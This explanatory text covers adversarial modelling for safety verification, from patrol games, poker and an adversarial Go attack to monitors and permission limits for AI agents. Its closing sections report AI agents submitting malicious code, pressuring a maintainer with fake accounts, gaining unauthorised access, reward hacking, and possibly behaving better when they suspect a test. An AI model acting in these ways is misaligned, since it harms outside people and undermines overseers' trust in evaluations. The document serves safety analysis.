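The first row is from Pita and colleagues and the others are from Nguyen and colleagues. The 13 to 1 result is strong evidence that a better model of the players can beat MATCH. The result for the experts, 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, is much weaker evidence, because a fair coin tossed nine times lands heads at least six times about a quarter of the time. The weights came from online players. When the researchers later fitted them to the experts, all three weights were larger, but the researchers had too little access to the experts to test the new weights.

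Even with the experts as attackers, the subjective-utility plan did better than the plan for perfectly rational attackers in all 22 settings, and significantly better in 19 of them. The experts chose somewhat better than the online players, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but they were far from perfect.

The researchers also improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's sacrifice in subjective utility and using the behavioural model to choose β. The subjective-utility plan won against this version in only five settings and lost in three. Much of its advantage over the original MATCH seems to come from knowing what the players cared about. Once MATCH uses that information, it matters less whether the defender optimises against the model's predictions or limits the damage from deviations. But this version of MATCH depends on fitted data, which the original was designed to avoid.

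Both teams measured the defender's average result against many players, most of them ordinary people choosing gates for a small bonus. A port or an airport may instead face one attacker who has prepared for months. The method with the best average can still do badly against that attacker, as the plan for random attackers does in the two-target example.

### Snares in Ugandan parks

Researchers have a long record of attacks for poaching but not for terrorism. Rangers carry GPS on patrol, remove the wire snares they find and record the locations. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, uses such records to forecast where poachers will strike and to plan patrols.

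*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers changed their model of poachers. The first version, in 2014, used subjective utility quantal response. A 2016 version added hidden variables for the snares that rangers miss, but a later team found it brittle in practice. From 2017 the researchers relied mainly on decision trees, which sort places by features such as distance to a river or a village. Decision trees can forecast attacks without a model of what poachers want, which quantal response requires.

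A ranger's failure to find a snare is weak evidence that there was none. Say that one square kilometre in five contains snares, and that a patrol finds them 30% of the time when they are there. After three patrols find nothing, the probability that snares are present is still

0.2 × 0.7³ / (0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.08.

A model that treats such places as free of poaching will underestimate the risk there. It will also tend to send rangers back to places they already know, because those have the most recorded snares.

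In a one-month field test in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, rangers searched two areas that they had rarely patrolled and that the model had rated as risky. They found an elephant with its tusks cut off, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares. These finds were valuable, but the test had no comparison group, so they are only weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

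In a five-month test in the same park, rangers patrolled 27 areas without knowing which ones the model had rated as risky. They found 15 signs of poaching in about 130 kilometres of walking in the high-risk areas, and 4 in about 320 kilometres elsewhere. The rate per kilometre was roughly ten times higher in the high-risk areas, but with only 19 finds, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30.

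*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that further blind tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia also supported the model's ranking of areas by risk. In north-east China, rangers testing a similar forecast found 42 snares and met probable poachers three times.

These tests show that the models can tell risky areas from safer ones over a few months, but not that patrols based on the forecasts reduce poaching, because poachers react to patrols. Kong and colleagues cite research in which stronger patrols lowered poaching in one place but moved some of it to neighbouring areas.

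The forecasts also go out of date. Some parks have 20 years of records, but Kong and colleagues train their models on at most the latest three years because staffing, land use and the prices of wildlife products change so much. They score the models by the share of places flagged as risky that had recorded poaching, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, where 1 is perfect. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, a simple logistic regression scored 0.12 for 2014, 0.18 for 2015 and 0.26 for 2016, while their new model scored 0.12, 0.20 and 0.30. The scores varied more between years than between the two models, but they depend partly on how common recorded poaching was in each year, so they don't measure model quality alone.

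### Whether to fit the attacker

A defender rarely knows whether the next attacker will choose well. In the original two-target example, once the guard spends 71.4% of the time at the first target, each further percentage point moved there from the second lowers the expected loss against a random attacker by 0.03 and raises it against a perfect one by 0.04. If more than 4/7 of attackers (about 57%) choose at random, the defender minimises the average loss by always guarding the first target. Below that share, the cautious plan of guarding it 71.4% of the time is best. To choose between the two plans, the defender therefore needs only enough data to tell whether the share is above or below 57%.

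Rangers may well be able to collect that much data. They face many poachers, so an average is a sensible measure of success, and the loss from one bad forecast is limited. They can also tell within months, from new snares, whether the model still works. The field tests and the 13 to 1 result against MATCH are the best evidence for fitting a model in these conditions.

The best evidence supports a robust plan against terrorism. There are hardly any attacks to learn from, and a single one may cause most of the harm the patrols are meant to prevent. People's apparent rationality varies widely even between similar games, with λ values from 0.01 to 1.39, so an estimate from experiments is a weak basis for a port's defences. Attackers who know that the defender is learning can also fake their behaviour. PROTECT's choice of λ = 1.5 is easier to defend as a hedge against missed patrols and a range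 of attackers than as a measurement of any attacker's rationality.

Recent work on poaching combines the two approaches. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* estimates how uncertain the forecast is in each place and plans patrols accordingly, which it calculates increases snare detection by 30% on average. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) fits poachers' behaviour with a diffusion model, the kind of AI model best known for generating images. It then plans random patrols against an adversary who may depart from the fitted behaviour within set limits. Kong and colleagues point out that this method doesn't account for snares that rangers miss.

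The evaluations of ARMOR and PROTECT date from their first years of use. Researchers have continued to develop PAWS and planned to bring it to about 800 parks through SMART, a program rangers already use to record patrols. The newest forecasting model, from Kong and colleagues, has so far been tested only on past records from the two Ugandan parks, where it scored 7% and 10% higher than the best earlier method. They propose field pilots as the next step.

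## Opponents who act improbably on purpose

Rangers who rarely find snares in one corner of a park may stop patrolling it, which gives poachers a reason to go there. An action that has been rare can become common once somebody benefits from it, as with the keys on Monniaux's photocopier.

Suppose ordinary drivers make a manoeuvre that causes an automated car to crash once in a million encounters. If a share q of drivers learn about this and do it deliberately, the probability of a crash becomes roughly

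0.000001 + q.

With one such driver in 10,000, a crash is about 100 times as likely as the model predicts, and better data on accidental manoeuvres would hardly change the result.

An opponent may find the harmful act by reading a published model. An opponent whose behaviour supplies the data can mislead the modeller while the model is still learning. Anyone who can try the system often enough can search for situations it handles badly, even without knowing how it works.

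### Betting on a model of a poker player

Researchers can measure this problem in poker programs. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) studied a two-player version of Texas Hold'em. They typically recorded five million hands played by a program, modeled its play and computed the *best response*, which is the strategy that wins the most against that model.

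The alternative is to play a Nash equilibrium, which guarantees a certain average result, v, against any opponent. Poker researchers measure exploitability from that baseline. If u(s, t) is the average result of strategy s against opponent t, the exploitability of s is

max over t of [v − u(s, t)].

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, but it wins little from weak opponents because it is not tailored to exploit their mistakes.

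Johanson and colleagues propose a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. It assumes that the opponent follows the fitted model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the player most. The player's strategy is an equilibrium of this modified game. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium, and at p = 1 it is the best response to the model. They give the example of a rival program whose designer has probably changed it a little since the last match, so one might expect it to play 75% of hands as before.

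For example, suppose that in a model of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The best response is to play paper every time, which gains 0.25 per round if the model is right but loses 1 per round if the opponent always plays scissors. With p = 0.75, the restricted Nash response plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It gains 0.167 per round if the model is right, two thirds of the best response's gain, and its worst average loss is 0.333, one third of the best response's. Randomizing between the best response and the equilibrium strategy, with the same worst average loss, would gain only 0.083.

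Johanson and colleagues proved that, among all strategies with the same limit on their worst loss, none does better against the model than the restricted Nash response. Choosing p therefore means choosing how much one is prepared to lose if the model is wrong.

In the poker experiments, p was chosen so that each strategy's exploitability was about 100 millibets per hand in a simplified version of the game. A millibet is a thousandth of the basic bet, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

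| Opponent modelled | Best response: against it | Best response: worst result against others | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: worst result against others | Equilibrium: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |

The figures are millibets won per hand, and the "others" are seven programs that the strategy was not designed to beat. None of the seven was designed to exploit the strategy, so its losses of up to 701 came from ordinary play that differed from the model. A best response could lose several thousand against an opponent designed to exploit it.

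The restricted responses were also less sensitive to small errors. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their designers had run the same algorithm. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets per hand from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 won. For the restricted responses, the same mix-up reduced winnings by only 6 millibets out of 111.

Using a model of one opponent still reduces winnings against others. The restricted response to A60 won an average of about 7 millibets per hand against the seven other programs, while the equilibrium strategy won about 51. Against A60, the restricted response won 489 millibets per hand more than the equilibrium strategy, so it was the better choice if A60 was the opponent in more than about 8% of matches.

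### Models fitted to too little play

The proof assumes that the fitted model describes the opponent correctly whenever the opponent follows it. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. Their opponent was an aggressive program similar to one called Orange, which even a perfect counter-strategy could beat by only 28 millibets per game. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the restricted response both easier to exploit and worse against the real opponent. The model had no observations for many situations, and its default prediction there was that the opponent would call (match the current bet).

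A million games the program played against itself were no use either. A sensible player avoids many situations, so games between two sensible players don't show what either would do in them. The data became useful when the program played against an opponent that never folded and called or raised at random, which forced the program into unfamiliar positions. Recordings of ordinary traffic have much the same gap, because drivers seldom put each other in the situations that someone provoking an automated car would create.

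Johanson and Bowling therefore replaced the single p with a separate one for each situation, based on how much data the model has there. Where there are few observations, the program mostly assumes a worst-case opponent. This seems a sensible rule for safety models too, since it relies on data for common behaviour and on worst-case reasoning for rare behaviour. It protects against having too little data, but not against an opponent who supplies plenty of misleading data.

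### Attackers who imitate somebody else

Some patrol software learns what an attacker wants by trying different schedules and observing which target the attacker chooses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit this. For example, one guard protects two targets, A and B, and the defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes an unguarded target. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B.

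If the defender knows these values, the best plan is to guard A three quarters of the time. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average. Suppose instead that the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1, during the learning period and afterwards. The defender learns to guard each half the time. Attacking A now gains the attacker 1.5 and the defender loses 0.5, both twice as much as before. The defender can't detect the lie, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally would behave identically.

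*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) names this kind of lie and describes it as probably the simplest and most natural. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games the attacker can always do best by misleading the defender into adopting the plan meant for a worst-case attacker. The defender could have computed that plan without observing anyone, so it gains nothing from learning. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to games in which the two sides' interests need not conflict, and shows that the deceiver can always compute a lie that is at least close to optimal.

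The result that the defender ends up no worse off than with no data assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence forever. Gan and colleagues leave out a sudden change of behaviour because it would reveal the deception, but that hardly matters to someone planning a single large attack. If such an attacker pretends that B is worth only a hundredth as much as A, the defender learns to guard A 99% of the time, and a surprise attack on B succeeds with probability 0.99. The worst-case plan would have halved that probability.

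The defender can discourage lying by committing in advance to a rule for using what it learns. In the example, it could guard B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5 whenever the attacker appears to value the targets equally. An attacker who keeps up that pretence then has to attack B, which is slightly less protected, and gains 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would have gained by telling the truth.

Gan and colleagues also tested such rules in randomly generated games. When the attacker could imitate only randomly generated types, the defender lost very little by ignoring the possibility of lies. When they added one type whose gains exactly equalled the defender's losses, the loss from ignoring lies became large, because that was the type worth imitating. The best rule sometimes recovered nearly everything the defender would have achieved against an honest attacker. Finding that rule requires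 a list of the types the attacker might be, which is also a modelling assumption.

Data poisoning probably matters less for snaring than for terrorism. When many poachers act independently, each contributes only a few snares to the data and gains little from misleading the rangers.

### Weak play that beats a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, learned by playing against itself. When it looks ahead, it models its opponent as a copy of itself.

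Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a Go program solely to beat another, KataGo. The attacker had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's neural network, but it could run the network on any position to see its output. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and its training used less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. The attacker played so badly in general that it lost to human amateurs.

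The attacker lets KataGo build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until one or two moves before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it. The post also reports that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat KataGo by hand with this method. In a comment on the post, KataGo's developer suggested that its network had learned a simple rule for judging a group's safety that works in more than 99.9% of cases. Large rings seldom arose when KataGo played itself, so its training did little to favor a better rule. The rule's average accuracy is almost irrelevant against an opponent who can create the exceptions at will.

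Researchers then tried to remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each.

| KataGo version or defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2022 network | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Extra training from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
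| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row is from Wang and colleagues. All the attacks in the table exploited rings, but the ring's size or the stones inside it varied. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defended programs needed new training for each one.

The defences did help, and each program soon learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained against. After the nine rounds, one attacker trained with little computing won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection might eventually work. But the weakness may go beyond rings. Another attacker found an unrelated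 mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move.

These win rates are a lower bound on how exploitable KataGo was. If a search finds no successful attack, a better search might still find one, so a defence that passes testing lacks the guarantee that an equilibrium strategy has.

Top players have since beaten strong programs in very different ways. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently won by playing well. A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said that playing like a fool was enough to beat today's best programs (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke described confusing, messy moves that lead the program on until its play collapses,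 and said that people could win this way even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Ke's account suggests that the weakness persists, but it doesn't give win rates against a particular version. KataGo has released a new transformer network that, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, misreads complicated fights less often. That improvement is in ordinary games, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to ring attacks. Measuring how much has changed would require training a new attacker against the current network.

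### Pedestrians and cautious cars

A pedestrian can exploit an automated car without any computing. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball describes crossing the road as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when the law gives them priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car that always brakes when it has room removes that risk. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the predicted consequences, pedestrians will act "with impunity", neighbourhoods will become friendlier to people on foot, and automated cars will be slow enough in cities to put buyers off.

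The argument depends on pedestrians recognising that a car is automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that people who can't tell whether a human is driving may go on waiting. In the earlier crossing example, going first was worthwhile if the car would fail to stop less than about 2% of the time. If human drivers fail to stop half the time, a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should wait until about 96% of them are automated. A pedestrian who can tell them apart need not wait for the rest of the traffic to become automated, and today's driverless taxis are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs.

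Field evidence only partly supports the prediction. In a 2016 study, Stanford researchers disguised a driver as an empty car seat and found that most pedestrians behaved much as they would around an ordinary car. But these pedestrians had little experience with driverless cars and no reason to trust one.

People have interfered with automated cars on purpose. By the end of 2018, people in Chandler, Arizona, had attacked Waymo's test vans at least 21 times, and one driver had repeatedly tried to force them off the road. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A cone almost never lands on a bonnet by chance, so the probability estimated from traffic data would be negligible. In 2024, two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo taxi and kept it from leaving while they asked the passenger for her phone number.

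These incidents show that people can exploit a car's caution to stop it. But they involve protest, hostility and harassment, whereas Millard-Ball's argument is about ordinary people who want to cross sooner. They also don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many encounters passed without trouble. Waymo's crash record doesn't settle the question either, because a taxi that a prankster blocks for five minutes isn't counted as a crash.

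The harm depends on which model the car uses. A car that relies on pedestrians staying put may be unable to stop for someone who steps out to test it. If a worst-case check makes the car slow down enough beforehand, stepping out delays the passengers instead. A guarantee against collisions doesn't ensure that the car will arrive, so designers who want to limit deliberate delays need a separate requirement for progress.

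Sounding the horn, recording persistent obstruction or sending help to a trapped passenger would discourage people from blocking the car without putting anyone's life at risk. In theory, making the car less predictable is another remedy. In the crossing example, pedestrians would have a reason to wait if the car failed to stop about 2% of the time. But no regulator should accept a car that occasionally hits people to deter others.

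### Limiting the loss or hiding the model

In poker, the restricted response to A60, which combines a fitted model with a worst case, won about six times as much from A60 as the equilibrium strategy did, and its worst-case loss was around 100 millibets per hand. That is a good trade-off when many small losses can be averaged. But when one exploited mistake can kill somebody, the tolerable worst-case loss may be so small that the fitted model can hardly influence the plan. Even in rock-paper-scissors, the model has no effect on the restricted response if p is below two thirds.

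Keeping a fitted model secret makes some attacks harder. Wang and colleagues' attacker trained by repeatedly playing a copy of KataGo, and a company would slow such a search by not releasing its program and limiting how often outsiders can query it. But the attack also worked against other programs, including two whose code was not public. Once people understood the ring trick, they could try it on any opponent without further access.

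Secrecy is an even weaker defence on the road, where every encounter reveals something about the car. The Register (2016) notes that pedestrians who don't already know that automated cars give way will find out by interacting with them. A designer could hide that behaviour only by changing it. Hiding the model would also prevent outside auditors from checking its assumptions, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who supplies the data.

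The defender can benefit from being open with such an attacker. Gan and colleagues' rule for discouraging lies works only if the attacker knows about it, so they suggest that the defender might announce it. As in the patrol games, the defender only needs to keep secret where the guards will be on a given day.

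## AI agents as the other agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. When such agents operate around a verified system, the safety proof needs an assumption about how they behave. Some can search for a system's weak points, as the program that beat the Go program KataGo did, which is a reason to use a worst-case model. But engineers can run an agent thousands of times and log everything it does, so a probabilistic model fitted to data is more promising for AI agents than for pedestrians.

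### Searching for the gap in a model

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, argues that how accurate a safety model must be depends on the adversary. Weak models are often enough against a typical human, but a powerful AI system will look for weaknesses in the model and try to exploit them.

Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. The usual digital model of a memory chip assumes that reading one cell leaves the others unchanged. In real chips, repeatedly reading certain cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, and attackers can use this to extract cryptographic keys. This pattern of reads is rare unless somebody produces it on purpose, like the key combination on Monniaux's photocopier.

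Rowhammer also shows that a worst-case proof could cover every possible sequence of reads and writes and still be wrong, because its model assumes perfect memory. Omohundro proposes modeling the electrical effect as well, then rewriting programs so they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns.

Updates are another reason for caution, because a model of an agent's behavior fitted to one version can be badly wrong about the next. In simulated tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider's software in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Over three successive OpenAI models, the rate rose from 0% to 7% and then to 32%.

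Agents that keep learning raise the same problem even without a new release. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse robot that trains in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange therefore wants certificates that mark such routes as uncertified and that the verifier updates as the robot's behaviour changes.

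### Proving safety from permissions

Engineers can limit what an agent is able to do and prove that nothing within those limits causes serious harm, without having to predict the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices through a payment program that accepts only approved suppliers and at most $2,000 a day. Whatever the agent does, the company can lose at most $2,000 a day to wrong payments. The proof depends only on the payment program, so it still holds after an update to the agent. But ten copies of the agent could lose $20,000 a day unless they share one limit.

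Limits on single actions are not enough when actions that are harmless alone can cause harm together. An agent that may read private files and send email can leak the files. CaMeL, the system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), therefore tracks where each piece of data comes from. It protects against instructions that an attacker hides in an email or a web page.

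In CaMeL, one language model turns the user's request into a short program. Another model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels every piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against security rules before each action. If a hidden instruction makes the reading model return an attacker's address, the interpreter can refuse to send a confidential file there. The guarantee holds whatever the reading model returns, but it doesn't stop a false summary from misleading the user.

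On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. That is a modest drop, given that the guarantee doesn't depend on how the reading model behaves.

Agents can complete far fewer tasks safely and correctly when a filter checks their actions one at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and highlights one in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Repeated attempts can also defeat such a filter. If it catches each unsafe action independently with probability 0.94, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 0.46. The 5% figure comes from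 a single study whose tasks differed from CaMeL's, so the gap between it and CaMeL's 77% may reflect the tasks as well as the designs.

Verification also depends on stating the rules correctly. On one benchmark in the survey, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, a verifier can produce a valid proof that an agent obeys it, but that proof doesn't show that the agent obeys the intended rule.

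The proof must also assume the permissions the agent actually has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A proof that assumed no internet access would have failed in all four cases.

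### What repeated runs can establish

Engineers can start every run of an AI agent from the same state, whereas a person remembers earlier experiments. If the model stays fixed and its tasks come from the same source, separate runs are close to independent trials. Engineers could run 3 million of these trials, which nobody could do with pilots or pedestrians, and if none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence.

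After the four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training and found no other cases as severe. An automatic screen found signs of internet access, which an agent needs to break into an outside system, in only 9.2 million of them. The rate among those transcripts is about one in 2.3 million, assuming the scan caught every case. Dividing by all 481 million gives about one in 120 million, which is a poor estimate of the risk because it includes agents without internet access.

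### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's traces

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts danger while an agent is working. The monitor learns a *Markov chain* from recorded runs. A Markov chain is a Markov decision process without free choices, so the current state fixes the probability of each possible next state.

To build the chain, engineers choose a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. The engineers then run the robot many times and record each run as a sequence of states, called a *trace*.

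The software counts how often each state follows each other state. In Wang and Wei's example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 steps, which gives a probability of about 0.17. Some possible transitions never occur in the traces. To avoid treating them as impossible, the software adds 1 to the count of every possible transition:

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times state j followed state i, nᵢ is the number of steps from state i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow it. With 30 recorded steps from a state and two possible next states, a next state that never occurred gets an estimated probability of 1/32, or about 3%. This is a sensible estimate but not a safe upper bound, because the true probability could still be nearly 10%.

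A model checker then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. Suppose a robot with the stove on next switches it off, which ends the task, with probability 0.8, and leaves the kitchen with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. If x is the risk from inside the kitchen and y the risk from outside,

x = 0.2y and y = 0.3 + 0.7x,

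so x is about 0.07 and y about 0.35. The robot therefore has a 93% chance of staying safe while it is in the kitchen and a 65% chance once it leaves.

At run time, the monitor works out the current state and looks up this probability. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot in the example would trigger the monitor when it left the kitchen, before it broke the ten-minute rule.

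Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Response when the threshold is crossed | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
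| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings to the agent prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved most of its usefulness. But a warning works only if the agent heeds it, so it offers little protection against an agent that is looking for a way to cause harm.

They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, it gave up to 38.66 seconds' notice of a collision, but it also raised false alarms in all the safe scenarios, so the long notice doesn't show that it could tell dangerous scenarios from safe ones. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave 0.34 and 12.57 seconds' notice in the two collision scenarios.

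Each chain came from only 30 traces. Wang and Wei's simplest bound requires 185 traces (ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²), rounded up) for 95% confidence that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. An error of 0.1 is far too large for most safety claims. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million traces, which is demanding but possible for software.

A Markov chain assumes that only the current state matters, but an agent's earlier experience can change what it does. If the chosen states leave out that experience, more traces would not correct the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work in view, 70% of them cheated, compared with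 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A chain whose states describe only the current problem would give both groups the same probability of cheating. An engineer could fix this by adding "has seen an accepted cheat" to the state, but would first have to recognize that it matters.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests. One test covers *reward hacking*, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task as intended. In the tracker's results, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

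An uncertainty set that covers "any AI agent" would have to run from 0.8% to at least 62.8%, which is almost too wide to be useful. Knowing the developer barely narrows the range, because Google's models alone run from 8.0% to 62.8%. A verifier who uses one of these rates has to know exactly which model the other agent is running, and someone has to check that the model hasn't changed.

The average also doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. An average rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean 0.8% in each, or 20% in one and none in the rest. If the verified system meets the agent only in that scenario, the relevant rate is 20%, which is 25 times the published rate.

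Cheating by AI agents is hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, an agent that never cheats will appear to cheat in about 1% of its runs, which is more often than GPT-6.2 Astra did. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for those loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

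Estimates of how often AI agents cheat can differ widely, even on one benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites an audit by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security exercises. Kouremetis tested 22 models and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The two figures use different denominators and probably different models, so they don't contradict each other, but a modeller could easily pick the wrong one. The strictest warning in the instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some warnings. A fitted cheating rate therefore applies only to agents given similar instructions.

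### Agents that recognise a test

AISI's simulated tests followed a real incident. In July 2026, AISI asked AI agents with internet access to solve a security exercise. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

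In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and built 100 new scenarios. Each new scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve an exercise, and the researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, in 8%. The scenarios were chosen to tempt an agent, so the 60% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

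Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often. Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also recognised the purpose of the test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned its possible purpose in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore conclude they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better behaviour.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let r be the measured rate of misbehaviour and a the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test. The rate in the other runs is at most

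r / (1 − a),

which it reaches if the agent always behaves well when it suspects a test. A low measured rate is fairly informative if a is moderate. In November 2026, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quoted the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. With a at 0.43, the true rate is at most 1.75 times the measured one, provided the remaining transcripts resemble real use. With a at 0.99, it could be 100 times as high.

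An agent's suspicion that a scenario is fake can also raise the measured rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. An agent may attack more readily if it believes no real people are involved, so the 32% may be too high. A modeller therefore doesn't know in advance whether to adjust a rate up or down to correct for such suspicion.

Two models can also have a rate of zero for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If an attack became easier, GPT-5.5's rate would probably rise more than Opus 5.5's.

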